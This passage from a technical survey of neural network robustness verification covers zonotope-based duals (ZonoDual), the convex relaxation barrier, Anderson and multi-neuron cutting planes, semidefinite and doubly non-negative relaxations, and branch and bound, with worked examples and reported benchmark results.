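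With m generators there are at most 2m corners, and sorting takes O(m log m) time. If the program also restricts the pair to a rectangle, there are at most 2m + 9 candidates. The candidates don't depend on ρ, so the program finds them only once. Each later evaluation takes O(m) time per pair, and a GPU can handle many pairs at once.

The bound depends on which neurons are paired. For example, consider a network made of two copies of the running example, with separate inputs and an output equal to the sum of their outputs. Pairing the two neurons within each copy gives the true minimum, −4, at ρ = 0. Pairing neurons from different copies gives two full squares and a bound of −8, which the best multipliers raise only to −6.

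For fully connected networks, Jordan and colleagues score each possible pair of neurons by the dot product of the absolute values of their rows in E, so neurons with no generator in common score zero. For convolutional networks, they use a faster rule that pairs neurons at neighbouring positions or in different channels at the same position, since such neurons usually depend on some of the same pixels.

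### Merging the pairs

ZonoDual starts from Wong and Kolter's multipliers and improves them by supergradient ascent on the pairs. It then merges pairs into larger groups and evaluates the dual once more. Merging can't loosen the bound at the same ρ if the program solves the groups exactly.

The larger groups require a mixed-integer solver, which represents each ambiguous ReLU with a 0-or-1 variable. A group of 20 neurons has up to about a million on/off combinations, but the solver can usually rule out most of them. It can also stop early if ZonoDual uses its proven lower bound.

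Jordan and colleagues measured the effect of each stage on a fully connected MNIST network with 960 hidden neurons. The table shows average lower bounds on a classification margin, with cumulative running times. The runs in the last two columns also used tighter boxes from Bunel and colleagues' proximal method.

| Stage | Bound | Time | Bound with tighter boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ascent steps on pairs | −16.52 | 6.0 s | −13.02 | 11.3 s |
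| One evaluation with medium-sized groups | −11.73 | 7.4 s | −9.33 | 12.5 s |
| 50 ascent steps with the mixed-integer solver | −10.95 | 161 s | −8.96 | 101 s |
| One evaluation with larger groups | −5.63 | 169 s | −4.47 | 107 s |

Running the mixed-integer solver at every ascent step was a poor use of time. In the first run, it took about 154 seconds to improve the bound by 0.78, while the final evaluation took about 8 seconds to improve it by 5.32, so it makes sense to find the multipliers with pairs and use the larger groups only at the end. All the averages are still below zero, too low to prove robustness.

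A second test on the same network compared the average bound at each stage with that from the linear program for the triangle relaxation. ZonoDual's bound was 3.9 looser at the start, 2.9 tighter after ascent on pairs, and 7.7 tighter after merging in the last hidden layer. The whole run took 7 seconds. Adding boxes from interval propagation did not visibly change the averages, while adding boxes from the proximal method raised the final advantage to 10.1.

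### One output bound, or every neuron

The main experiments compared methods on one margin per image, the correct label's score minus the next label's. Perturbations were up to 0.1 for MNIST and 5/255 for CIFAR-10. In the next table, all methods bound only the output. The table shows average bounds relative to ZonoDual with pairs, so a positive number means a tighter bound.

| Method | MNIST Deep, time | Relative bound | CIFAR-10, time | Relative bound |
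|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal decomposition solver with boxes | 2.5 s | −8.6 | 1.5 s | −1.5 |
| Linear program, triangle relaxation | 4.8 s | −6.6 | 6.2 s | −1.2 |
| ZonoDual, pairs | 10.9 s | 0 | 7.6 s | 0 |
| Active set, a dual solver for a tighter relaxation | 16.9 s | −6.3 | 10.2 s | −0.5 |
| ZonoDual, last layer merged into groups of 20 | 23.1 s | +18.1 | 11.0 s | +4.9 |
| Linear program with one extra cut per neuron | 52.4 s | −5.9 | 21.3 s | −0.7 |

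ZonoDual gave the tightest average bounds, and merging the last layer helped far more than switching from boxes to pairs. The linear program finished first on both networks in the table, although the abstract presents ZonoDual as faster than linear programming. ZonoDual with pairs was only slightly faster on the fully connected network (5.7 seconds compared with 6.2).

The claim about speed fits the second experiment better. In that experiment, each competing method computed bounds for every neuron in turn before bounding the output. ZonoDual then built zonotopes from the resulting boxes and bounded the output. An arrow in the table marks this combination, and relative bounds are measured from the first such combination, which is set to zero.

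| Method | MNIST Deep, time | Relative bound | MNIST Wide, time | Relative bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal solver | 15.4 s | −11.5 | 8.3 s | −5.4 |
| Proximal solver → ZonoDual | 51.7 s | 0 | 36.4 s | 0 |
| Active set, 256 iterations | 138.9 s | −5.0 | 45.4 s | −1.4 |
| Active set, 256 → ZonoDual | 174.1 s | +2.3 | 73.3 s | +0.9 |
| Active set, 512 iterations | 289.3 s | −3.1 | 91.3 s | −0.1 |
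| Active set, 512 → ZonoDual | 324.1 s | +3.3 | 119.2 s | +1.2 |
| Linear program | 2,132.2 s | −8.2 | 387.1 s | −4.7 |

On MNIST Deep, the proximal solver with boxes was nearly 140 times as fast as the linear program, but its average bound was 3.3 looser. Adding ZonoDual more than tripled the proximal solver's time but gave a much tighter bound than the linear program in about a fortieth of the linear program's time. The linear program was already optimal for the triangle relaxation at every neuron, so a better solver for that relaxation could not have achieved this gain.

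The active-set method was more competitive on the smaller, fully connected network. With 256 iterations it took 29.5 seconds, while the proximal solver followed by ZonoDual took 52.0 seconds, but the active-set bounds were 2.0 looser on average.

These running times come from a shared cluster with several GPU models. Jordan and colleagues ran all methods for a given image on the same machine, so comparisons within a table are reasonable, but the exact times don't describe any single machine.

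### How many images it certifies

Jordan and colleagues also measured the share of MNIST images that each method could certify against every wrong label, because tighter bounds are useful to a verifier only if they prove more properties. PRIMA adds linear constraints on groups of neurons, and β-CROWN splits the problem into cases. The numbers for CROWN, PRIMA and β-CROWN come from an earlier paper, so their running times may have been measured on different hardware.

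| Network | Boxes, proximal solver | ZonoDual | CROWN | PRIMA | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 5×100 | 19.8% (7 s) | 28.5% (24 s) | 16.0% (1 s) | 51.0% (159 s) | 69.9% (102 s) |
| MLP 8×100 | 19.1% (15 s) | 21.8% (19 s) | 18.2% (1 s) | 42.8% (301 s) | 62.0% (103 s) |
| MLP 5×200 | 33.2% (8 s) | 41.8% (28 s) | 29.2% (2 s) | 69.0% (224 s) | 77.4% (86 s) |
| MLP 8×200 | 27.4% (17 s) | 29.7% (26 s) | 25.9% (6 s) | 62.4% (395 s) | 73.5% (95 s) |
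| ConvSmall | 16.6% (6 s) | 52.6% (38 s) | 15.8% (3 s) | 59.8% (42 s) | 72.7% (7 s) |

ZonoDual certified more images than the box solver on every network, and about three times as many on the convolutional one. The gains were only 2 to 3 points on the two 8× networks, which have more layers. A plausible reason is that DeepZ's approximation errors build up with depth.

PRIMA certified more images than ZonoDual on every network, but took roughly 7 to 16 times as long on the fully connected ones. The two took about the same time on ConvSmall. β-CROWN certified between 20 and 44 percentage points more of the images than ZonoDual, and was also faster on ConvSmall. This is partly because β-CROWN used case splitting and ZonoDual did not. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that adding splitting to ZonoDual might not be enough, because splitting can create millions of subproblems and β-CROWN bounds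 each very quickly.

In large networks, long lists of generators slow down even the pairs, although simple compression can halve the lists with little loss. The mixed-integer solver can't use a GPU and requires piecewise-linear activations, which excludes the sigmoid. Using approximate solutions instead of exact ones during ascent did not work because the resulting gradients led to poor multipliers.

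### Later ways to keep neuron dependence

Some later verifiers, such as PyRAT (*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, 2024), add linear constraints to the zonotope itself, which makes it a constrained zonotope. Finding a neuron's exact bounds then requires solving a linear program, so PyRAT instead assigns multipliers to the constraints and uses weak duality to get a valid bound.

*Out of the Shadows* (2025) compares exact and fast approximate bounds for constrained zonotopes on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance problems. Both versions verified every problem, so the approximate bounds were tight enough, at least for these small networks. The exact version was much slower, averaging 823.3 seconds.

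Another approach uses joint constraints for only a few neurons. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, choose these neurons by applying rules that other verifiers use to decide where to split. In their tests on fully connected MNIST networks, this let the Marabou verifier solve 49% more queries with 17% less running time.

Of these methods, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to ZonoDual. It keeps the exact image of the previous layer's set under the linear layer, which is a zonotope if the set is a box and an ellipsoid if it is an ℓ2 ball. It then bounds each activation layer from below by a linear function gᵀẑ + h, with g free to vary. In the notation of the decomposition dual, g is −ρ and h is a lower bound on the minimum of the ReLU program.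 ZonoDual makes the program tractable by dropping the dependence between groups of neurons, while Chiu and colleagues keep all the neurons together and accept a looser h.

They tested the method on ℓ2 perturbations. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where they applied the new constraint only to the first layer, the method certified 39.5% of images without case splitting and 49% with it. β-CROWN certified 12.5%. ZonoDual's experiments all used boxes, so these results don't establish which method is better on the same problem.

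## Using tighter relaxations of the activations

Solving the triangle relaxation exactly gives a bound of −3 on the running example, one unit below the true minimum. Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to every method that replaces each activation with a convex set relating only ẑ to z, including interval propagation, one-pass methods and both duals with box limits. The barrier also exists for sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling layers with separate windows, where the exact hull of each activation replaces the triangle. To get past the barrier, a relaxation has to use information that the triangle discards, such as the individual inputs summed in ẑ or how several neurons vary together.

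### How much the barrier costs

Salman and colleagues tested the fully solved triangle relaxation, Wong and Kolter's one-pass method, and a compromise that takes its intermediate bounds from the one-pass method and solves only the final linear programs. For the full solution, they could spread the linear programs over a cluster of 1,000 machines because neurons in the same layer don't depend on each other's bounds.

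The first section gave some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The table adds other perturbation sizes and a network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. As before, the last two columns are upper bounds on robust error, so lower values are tighter.

| Training and hidden layers | ε | Robust error from the exact solver | Triangle relaxation solved fully | One-pass method |
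|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2 × 100 | 0.02 | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples, 2 × 100 | 0.03 | 4.18% to 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On adversarial examples, 2 × 100 | 0.05 | 6.11% to 11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| On adversarial examples, 1 × 500 | 0.1 | 14.36% to 30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% |
| To make the one-pass bound tight, 2 × 100 | 0.2 | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |

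The network with one hidden layer is the most informative because even the one-pass method computes its intermediate bounds exactly. The triangle relaxation still overstates this network's robust error by at least 29 percentage points, all of which comes from the triangles.

In a second experiment, the researchers compared the largest ε that each verifier could certify for an image with the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded. On MNIST, the certified ε was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attack's for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times smaller for networks trained to make the one-pass bound tight. On CIFAR-10, the factor was between 1.5 and 2 for all networks. These factors are medians over only ten images per dataset, and they overstate the relaxation's share of the gap if the attack missed a closer adversarial example.

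Salman and colleagues point out that the barrier matters less to someone who can train the network to make its bounds accurate. Someone who has to verify a finished network can't do this.

### Taking the hull of a ReLU together with its linear layer

The triangle records only the sum ẑ₁ = x₁ + x₂, but the limits on x₁ and x₂ say more about z₁ than the limits on their sum do. In the running example, two further inequalities hold:

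z₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ and z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂.

The second inequality holds when the neuron is off, because then z₁ = 0 and 1 + x₂ is never negative. It also holds when the neuron is on, because then z₁ = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 1 + x₂ since x₁ ≤ 1. The first inequality follows in the same way. The triangle's upper side, z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, is the average of the two, so it is weaker than using both.

For the other neuron, the same reasoning gives z₂ ≤ min(1 + x₁, 1 − x₂). Adding two of these limits gives

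z₁ + z₂ ≤ (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 2,

and hence y ≥ −2. This is the true minimum, and it proves that y is always above −2.5 without splitting into cases.

These inequalities come from a relaxation that Anderson and colleagues introduced for mixed-integer programming. The relaxation is the convex hull of a ReLU together with the linear function that feeds it, over a box of inputs to that function. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) built a dual solver for it in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets*.

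For the general formula, let the neuron's pre-activation be b + Σ wᵢvᵢ, where the vᵢ are the values from the previous layer. Let pᵢ and Pᵢ be the smallest and largest values that wᵢvᵢ can take within the limits on vᵢ. As in the big-M form, a variable a between 0 and 1 represents how far the neuron is on. Then for every subset I of the inputs,

z ≤ Σ_{i∈I} (wᵢvᵢ − (1 − a)pᵢ) + a(b + Σ_{i∉I} Pᵢ).

The formula holds because a point in a convex hull is a weighted average of real states. Let a be the total weight of the states in which the neuron is on. Only those states contribute to z. For an input outside I, the formula uses the most they can contribute, aPᵢ. For an input in I, it subtracts the least that the "off" states can contribute, (1 − a)pᵢ, from the average wᵢvᵢ.

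The m inputs of a neuron have 2ᵐ subsets. The empty and full subsets give the two upper constraints of the big-M form, with l and u from interval arithmetic, and the other 2ᵐ − 2 give new inequalities. The example has only two new inequalities per neuron, but each first-layer neuron in the CIFAR-10 network from the 2020 experiment has 48 inputs, and so about 280 trillion new inequalities.

De Palma and colleagues also found that the original formulation can be looser than a triangle relaxation with better limits, because it takes l and u from interval arithmetic on the preceding layer. In their example, which has two hidden layers of two neurons each, the original formulation gives −1.286 and the triangle relaxation gives −1.227. Interval arithmetic lets one pre-activation reach 3, while a linear program over the earlier layers limits it to 2.25. Their version therefore keeps the big-M constraints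 with the best available l and u, and adds the new inequalities.

### Finding the most violated inequality

A solver can't list trillions of inequalities, but it only needs the ones that the current solution violates. For fixed values of the vᵢ and a, the right-hand side of the formula is ab plus one number per input. That number is wᵢvᵢ − (1 − a)pᵢ if the input is in I and aPᵢ if it isn't. Choosing the smaller number for each input gives the smallest right-hand side, and therefore the most violated inequality. This takes time proportional to m, even though there are 2ᵐ inequalities.

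The best point for the triangle relaxation in the running example is x = (1, 0) with z₁ = z₂ = 1.5. The matching value of a is (ẑ − l)/(u − l) = ¾. For the first neuron, the choices are:

- for x₁, 1 + ¼ = 1.25 if it is in I, and ¾ if it isn't;
- for x₂, 0 + ¼ = 0.25 if it is in I, and ¾ if it isn't.

The smaller numbers are ¾ and ¼, so I contains only x₂ and the inequality is z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂. Its right-hand side is 1 at this point, so z₁ = 1.5 violates it by 0.5. The same search for the second neuron gives z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding just these two inequalities raises the bound from −3 to −2.

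A cutting-plane algorithm repeatedly solves a linear program and adds the most violated inequality for each neuron. This is slow on larger networks with a general-purpose solver, because each round requires solving another large linear program.

### An active-set dual solver

Adding the new inequalities to block Pₖ of the decomposition dual would turn its inner problem from a comparison of three numbers per neuron into a linear program with exponentially many constraints. De Palma and colleagues therefore give each inequality its own multiplier. Only lower and upper bounds then constrain the hidden variables, so the inner minimisation can set each one by checking the sign of its coefficient, as the Dvijotham dual does for activation values.

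This dual has exponentially many multipliers, but almost all of them can stay at zero, which may loosen the bound but can't invalidate it. The solver, which De Palma and colleagues call Active Set, proceeds as follows:

1. Run 500 iterations on the big-M dual, without any of the new inequalities.
2. Find the most violated inequality for each neuron at the current inner minimiser, and add its multiplier to the active set. Do this at two successive iterations.
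3. Improve all the active multipliers with Adam, setting any negative ones to zero after each step.
4. Return to step 2 after every 450 iterations.

In the running example, two new multipliers are enough. Setting both to 1 and all the others to zero turns the objective into

−z₁ − z₂ + (z₁ − 1 − x₂) + (z₂ − 1 + x₂) = −2.

Every variable cancels, so the dual value is exactly −2.

Step 2 is a heuristic. The inner minimiser usually isn't a solution of the relaxed problem, so the inequality it violates most may differ from the one a cutting-plane algorithm would add. The choice of inequality still matters a lot. When De Palma and colleagues added inequalities at random, the bounds were only marginally better than those of the triangle relaxation.

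They tested Active Set on the normally trained CIFAR-10 network from the 2020 experiment, using the first 3,450 test images. For comparison, Gurobi solved the triangle relaxation, added one inequality per neuron and solved again. After 600 iterations, Active Set's bounds were already better on average than Gurobi's, and they took about a twentieth of the time. With 1,050 or 1,650 iterations, its bounds were significantly tighter and it was still faster. Part of the speedup comes from the GPU, as explained earlier. Gurobi also added only one round of inequalities, so its bounds are not the best that the relaxation allows, and the experiment doesn't measure how far Active Set was from that optimum.

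Active Set and the big-M solver ran on the same GPU, so comparing them avoids the hardware problem. In the time big-M took to run 850 iterations, Active Set completed its 500 initial iterations and 80 more with the new inequalities, and its bounds were markedly better. Switching to the tighter relaxation was therefore a better use of the time than running longer on the triangle relaxation.

Active Set's average advantage over Gurobi was smaller on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. On an MNIST network with 4,804 hidden neurons, it needed 2,500 iterations to reach a comparable result. Adding the extra inequalities to the triangle relaxation also tightened Gurobi's bounds less on the MNIST network, so the tighter relaxation itself was less useful there.

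Each iteration also takes longer once the set contains new inequalities. An inequality uses only the weights in its subset I, so the solver needs a different masked copy of the weight matrix for each one. Standard convolution routines apply the same weights everywhere in the image, so they don't work with these masks. De Palma and colleagues wrote their own routine, which needs 16 to 64 times less memory and arithmetic on these networks than writing out the full matrix.

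### Constraints on several neurons at once

The Anderson relaxation still treats each neuron separately. Suppose the output of the running example were y + x₁. A third hidden neuron, ReLU(x₁ + 1), is always on, so adding it and a bias of −1 to the output supplies the x₁ term. The true minimum is then −1, but at x = (0, 0) both the triangles and the Anderson inequalities allow z₁ = z₂ = 1, which gives an output of −2.

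A joint inequality removes this point:

z₁ + z₂ ≤ (ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/2 + 1.

Moving (ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/2, which equals x₁, to the left makes the inequality easy to check in four cases. The left-hand side is x₁ if both neurons are on, x₂ if only the first is on, −x₂ if only the second is on, and −x₁ if both are off. None of these can exceed 1. With x₁ back on the right, the inequality becomes z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 1, so y + x₁ is at least −1. It also gives the true minimum of −2 for y.

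The proof depends on how ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ vary together. If the verifier used only the bounds [−2, 2] on each, it would have to allow ẑ₁ = ẑ₂ = 2, where z₁ + z₂ = 4 but the right-hand side is 3. Zonotope subproblems use the same kind of joint information, while multi-neuron relaxations write it as linear inequalities that any solver for the relaxed problem can use.

One such method, k-ReLU (2019), takes the joint convex hull of k neurons in a layer. These neurons have up to 2ᵏ on/off combinations, so k has to stay small. PRIMA (2022) approximates the hulls to reduce computation.

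#### Adding the constraints to bound propagation

Solving a linear program with many joint inequalities is slow. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), usually called GCP-CROWN, adds them to the backward sweep of a one-pass method instead. Suppose that a cutting plane has the form hᵀz + gᵀẑ ≤ t, and choose a multiplier γ ≥ 0. For every real input,

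output ≥ output + γ(hᵀz + gᵀẑ − t),

because the added term is never positive. The method bounds the right-hand side by the usual sweep. The only change is that γh and γg enter the coefficients of the neurons involved.

Applying this to y with the joint inequality above changes the coefficient of each z from −1 to −(1 − γ). For γ between 0 and 1, replacing each z with its upper line gives

y ≥ −(1 − γ)(x₁ + 2) − γ(x₁ + 1) = −x₁ − 2 + γ ≥ −3 + γ.

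The bound rises steadily from −3 at γ = 0 to −2 at γ = 1. A gradient method can improve γ together with the lower slopes, and the bound is valid for every γ ≥ 0.

Finding good cutting planes is the harder problem. According to Shmuel and Katz, GCP-CROWN takes them from a mixed-integer formulation of the problem, while a 2024 successor infers them from earlier branching. For example, if the verifier has ruled out the case in which neurons 1 and 2 are both on, then a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 holds in all remaining cases. The successor can't tighten the initial bound, because no branching has happened yet.

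#### Choosing only a few neurons

Shmuel and Katz's own method generates joint inequalities for only a small group of neurons, before any branching. It starts with single-neuron bounds from DeepPoly and scores each ambiguous neuron by estimating how splitting it would affect the output bounds. It then selects two or three neurons from the layer with the highest total score. Each neuron gets a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1, and at least two must be nonzero, which leaves 4 combinations for two neurons and 20 for three. The method uses each combination once with the slopes of the upper lines and once with the slopes of the lower lines.

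For each combination, the method computes a constant for every on/off case of the selected neurons and keeps the loosest, so that the inequality is valid in every case, as in the four-case check above. A linear-programming solver then uses the new inequalities to tighten the neurons' bounds. The procedure repeats up to ten times. After that, the Marabou verifier continues its search with DeepPoly alone, because repeating the method in every subproblem would take too long.

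Shmuel and Katz compared this with DeepPoly alone and with a version that generates joint inequalities for nearly all neurons. Each query had a time limit of 14,100 seconds, nearly four hours.

| Networks | Queries | Solved with a few neurons | Solved with DeepPoly alone | Solved with nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 40 |
| LeakyReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 98 | 33 | 0 |
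| LeakyReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 29 | 26 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 29 | 10 | 36 |
| LeakyReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 27 | 18 | 18 |

Most of the improvement over DeepPoly comes from one network, the LeakyReLU network with eight layers of 100 neurons. On the network with bilinear and softmax layers, using nearly all the neurons solved every query, so a small selection isn't always best. The reported 17% reduction in average running time is less reliable than the counts of solved queries, because each average covers only the queries that method solved. DeepPoly alone solved 156 of the first 272 queries according to the paper's text, but 174 according to its table. Only 174 is consistent with the reported 40% improvement.

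All six networks are MNIST classifiers with at most 800 hidden neurons. Shmuel and Katz leave a comparison with PRIMA, k-ReLU and β-CROWN to future work.

### Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation describes how neurons depend on each other through the products of their values. It begins by rewriting the ReLU exactly as three conditions:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and z(z − ẑ) = 0.

The last condition means that z is either 0 or ẑ. It is quadratic, so the relaxation introduces a matrix P with one entry for each product of two variables, such as x₁x₂ or z₁z₂. An extra row and column hold the variables themselves. The quadratic condition is then linear in the entries of P.

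In an actual network state, P equals vvᵀ, where v contains 1, the inputs and the activation values. The relaxation requires only that P be positive semidefinite, meaning that uᵀPu ≥ 0 for every vector u. So, for example, the entry for x₁² must be at least the square of the entry for x₁, but need not equal it.

In the running example, adding the quadratic conditions for the two neurons and rearranging gives

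(z₁ + z₂ − x₁)² + (z₁ − z₂ − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂².

The right-hand side is at most 2 on the square, so z₁ + z₂ − x₁ is at most √2. Since x₁ ≤ 1,

y ≥ −(1 + √2) ≈ −2.41.

The argument uses only linear combinations of products and the fact that squares are non-negative, so it also holds for the entries of P. The semidefinite relaxation therefore proves that y is always above −2.5, which the triangle relaxation can't do.

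This is also the relaxation's best bound. The relaxation allows a solution with x₁ = 1, z₁ = z₂ ≈ 1.21 and x₂ = 0, in which the entry for x₂² is 1 rather than 0. No real input has these values, but the matrix is positive semidefinite.

Semidefinite relaxations aren't always tighter than triangle relaxations, as Salman and colleagues note. Consider a single ReLU with input x between −1 and 3 and output z. At x = 1, the triangle relaxation allows z up to 1.5, while the semidefinite relaxation allows z up to ½ + √5/2 ≈ 1.62. This is because the quadratic condition gives (z − x/2)² = x²/4, and the input limits allow the matrix entry for x² to be as large as 2x + 3 = 5. A verifier can combine the two by adding the triangle's upper side as a constraint in the semidefinite relaxation.

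#### Why memory limits them

The matrix P has a row and a column for every input and neuron, so its number of entries grows with the square of their total number. For the CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs and 6,244 hidden neurons, P would have about 87 million entries and take up 0.7 gigabytes in double precision, while the multipliers of the decomposition dual take up 50 kilobytes. Interior-point methods, the standard algorithms for semidefinite programs, also need several matrices of this size, and their work per iteration grows with the cube of the number of rows.

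A first-order dual solver avoids storing P. For any multipliers m on the linear constraints, the objective has the form r(m) + ⟨S(m), P⟩, where r(m) is a number, S(m) is a matrix and the brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. If the diagonal of P adds up to at most T, then every permitted P gives at least

r(m) + T · min{0, smallest eigenvalue of S(m)}.

The limits on the variables give T. An iterative method can estimate the smallest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying S(m) by vectors. These products consist mainly of forward and backward passes through the network, so the matrix never has to be stored in memory. De Palma and colleagues say a 2019 solver by Dvijotham and others is significantly faster than off-the-shelf semidefinite solvers.

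As with other duals, only the final evaluation has to be safe. Iterative methods usually approach the smallest eigenvalue from above, so stopping one early can make the bound too high. The verifier needs a guaranteed lower limit on the eigenvalue before it reports a result.

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) takes a different approach. It uses the semidefinite relaxation to derive a linear bound for a whole layer of ReLUs whose pre-activations lie in an ℓ2 ball, then uses that bound in an ordinary backward sweep. A variant of the running example shows why this can help. Let the inputs lie in a disc of radius 1 instead of the square. Each pre-activation is then between −√2 and √2, and the upper lines for the separate neurons give

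z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + √2, so y ≥ −2.41.

But the vector (ẑ₁, ẑ₂) also has length at most √2, so |ẑ₁| + |ẑ₂| is at most 2. Since each z equals (ẑ + |ẑ|)/2, z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 and y ≥ −2, which is the true minimum. For n neurons in a ball around zero, the same calculation reduces the constant term by a factor of √n. A ball encloses a box of inputs less tightly, so the advantage is clearest for ℓ2 perturbations.

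#### Requiring non-negative products

Some products in the semidefinite solution above have impossible signs. Each neuron has an "on" part, z, and an "off" part, z − ẑ, and neither can be negative. So the product of the two neurons' off parts can't be negative either, but in the solution it is about −0.21.

A doubly non-negative relaxation rules this out. It uses separate variables for the on and off parts of all the neurons, adds slack variables for the inequalities, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite with non-negative entries. In the running example, this excludes the solution at −2.41, so the best bound is tighter. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) plots the relaxed values of the same two neurons and finds that the new region lies strictly inside the semidefinite one.

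The relaxation comes from an exact reformulation. In 2022, Brown and colleagues showed that verifying a ReLU network is equivalent to solving a convex problem over completely positive matrices, which have the form BBᵀ, where B has no negative entries. The problem is still NP-hard, since even testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. Doubly non-negative matrices include all the completely positive ones and are much easier to test for.

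The matrix is larger than before, because each neuron now has two variables. For the same CIFAR-10 network it would have about 25,000 rows, with a non-negativity constraint on every entry. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of variables by writing the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. Such a matrix is always positive semidefinite, and the number of variables grows in proportion to the number of rows rather than to the square of that number.

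However, the problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum, whose value can be above the relaxation's true optimum. Like the value from an unfinished primal solver, it isn't a safe lower bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for multipliers that prove the solution globally optimal. In the ordinary semidefinite case, these multipliers are usually unique and easy to compute. Here, the many non-negativity constraints allow a family of multipliers, and those the solver returns may not prove optimality even when the solution is optimal. The method searches the family for multipliers that maximize the smallest eigenvalue of a certificate matrix. If that eigenvalue is at least zero, the solution is optimal and its value is a valid bound.

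Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100 networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ten neurons and one output. The results matched those of an exact mixed-integer solver in 95% of cases. They also tested 100 random networks of each of several wider and deeper sizes, and found the best doubly non-negative bound in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the size. The relaxation itself was exact in all but two instances, so most failures came from local minima. In 0.075% of queries, the bound matched the exact solution but the search for a certificate ran out of time.

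These networks are tiny, and their weights are random numbers between −1 and 1. Zhang and colleagues say it remains open whether the relaxation is often exact for larger, trained networks.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence on speed is also limited. In a timing test on artificial networks with k hidden layers of k neurons, an interior-point solver ran out of memory at k = 11 (121 hidden neurons), while the running time of the factorised version grew much more slowly. But every weight in these networks was 1, and the input region was a single point. The factorised solver often finds the right value, but the search for a certificate to prove it is a semidefinite program as large as the original, so it takes about as much memory as the method was meant to save. They leave making this search scale to future work.

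### Comparing the relaxations

The table gives the best bound on y that each relaxation allows in the running example, where the true minimum is −2. The last column gives the largest network tested with each relaxation, among those whose sizes the papers above state. The tests used different networks, properties and hardware, so the column can't be used to rank the methods.

| Relaxation | Size | Solvers | Best bound for y | Largest network reported |
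|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | Three inequalities per ambiguous neuron | Linear programming, dual ascent, proximal method | −3 | 6,756 hidden neurons, CIFAR-10 (De Palma and colleagues) |
| Anderson | Up to 2ᵐ − 2 more inequalities for a neuron with m inputs | Cutting planes, active-set dual | −2 | 6,756 hidden neurons, CIFAR-10 (De Palma and colleagues) |
| Partial multi-neuron | 8 or 40 joint inequalities per round | Dual ascent, then linear programming | −2 | 800 hidden neurons, MNIST (Shmuel and Katz) |
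| Semidefinite | A matrix with one row per input and neuron | Interior-point methods, first-order dual solvers | −2.41 | 10 hidden neurons, random weights (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Doubly non-negative | A matrix with at least two rows per neuron, all entries non-negative | Interior-point methods, two-column factorisation with a certificate | Between −2.41 and −2 | 10 hidden neurons, random weights; 121 in the timing test (Zhang and colleagues) |

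## Using dual bounds inside branch and bound

The triangle relaxation can't prove that y is always above −2.5 in the running example, but splitting the problem into cases can, because fixing a ReLU as on or off removes its triangle. Branch and bound repeats this splitting until the verifier has proved every case or found a counterexample. Its running time depends on the number of cases and how long each takes.

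### Splitting on ReLU states

Suppose the verifier has subtracted the property's threshold from the output, so that it has to prove the minimum positive. Branch and bound then works as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound for the whole problem, and stop if it is positive.
2. Take the unproved case with the lowest bound, which at first is the whole problem. Evaluate the network at an input that the bounding method found for this case. If the output is negative, the property is false.
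3. Otherwise, choose an ambiguous ReLU and split the case in two, with ẑ ≥ 0 in one half and ẑ ≤ 0 in the other.
4. Bound the two new cases, discard any with a positive bound, and return to step 2.

The property holds when no cases are left. De Palma and colleagues write that the search also ends when the smallest output found so far becomes positive. They must mean negative, since a positive output at one input proves nothing about the others.

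Once every ReLU in a case is fixed, no relaxation gap remains. But a dual solver that stops early may still leave an optimality gap, so a complete verifier has to run it longer or call an exact solver. If the search runs out of time, the lowest bound among the remaining cases is a valid bound for the original problem.

In the running example, let the verifier split the first neuron. If the neuron is off, then z₁ = 0 and y = −z₂ ≥ −2, which proves this case. If it is on, then z₁ = x₁ + x₂, and the upper line for the second neuron gives

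y ≥ −(x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1 = −(3x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1 ≥ −3.

This is no better than the bound before the split, so the verifier splits the second neuron as well. If that neuron is off, y = −(x₁ + x₂) ≥ −2, and if it is on, y = −2x₁ ≥ −2. The three final cases cover every input and each has a bound of −2, so y is always above −2.5.

### Enforcing a split through the box limits

The decomposition dual needs no new multiplier for a split. It only needs a different box limit, l = 0 for a neuron that is on or u = 0 for one that is off. The neuron then contributes

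- min{0, (ρ − c)u} if it is on;
- min{ρl, 0} if it is off.

The new limit directly constrains only the B copy of the pre-activation. The A copy can still have the wrong sign, but then the copies differ and ρ can penalize the difference. At the best multipliers, the bound equals that of the triangle relaxation with ẑ ≥ 0 or ẑ ≤ 0 added as a constraint.

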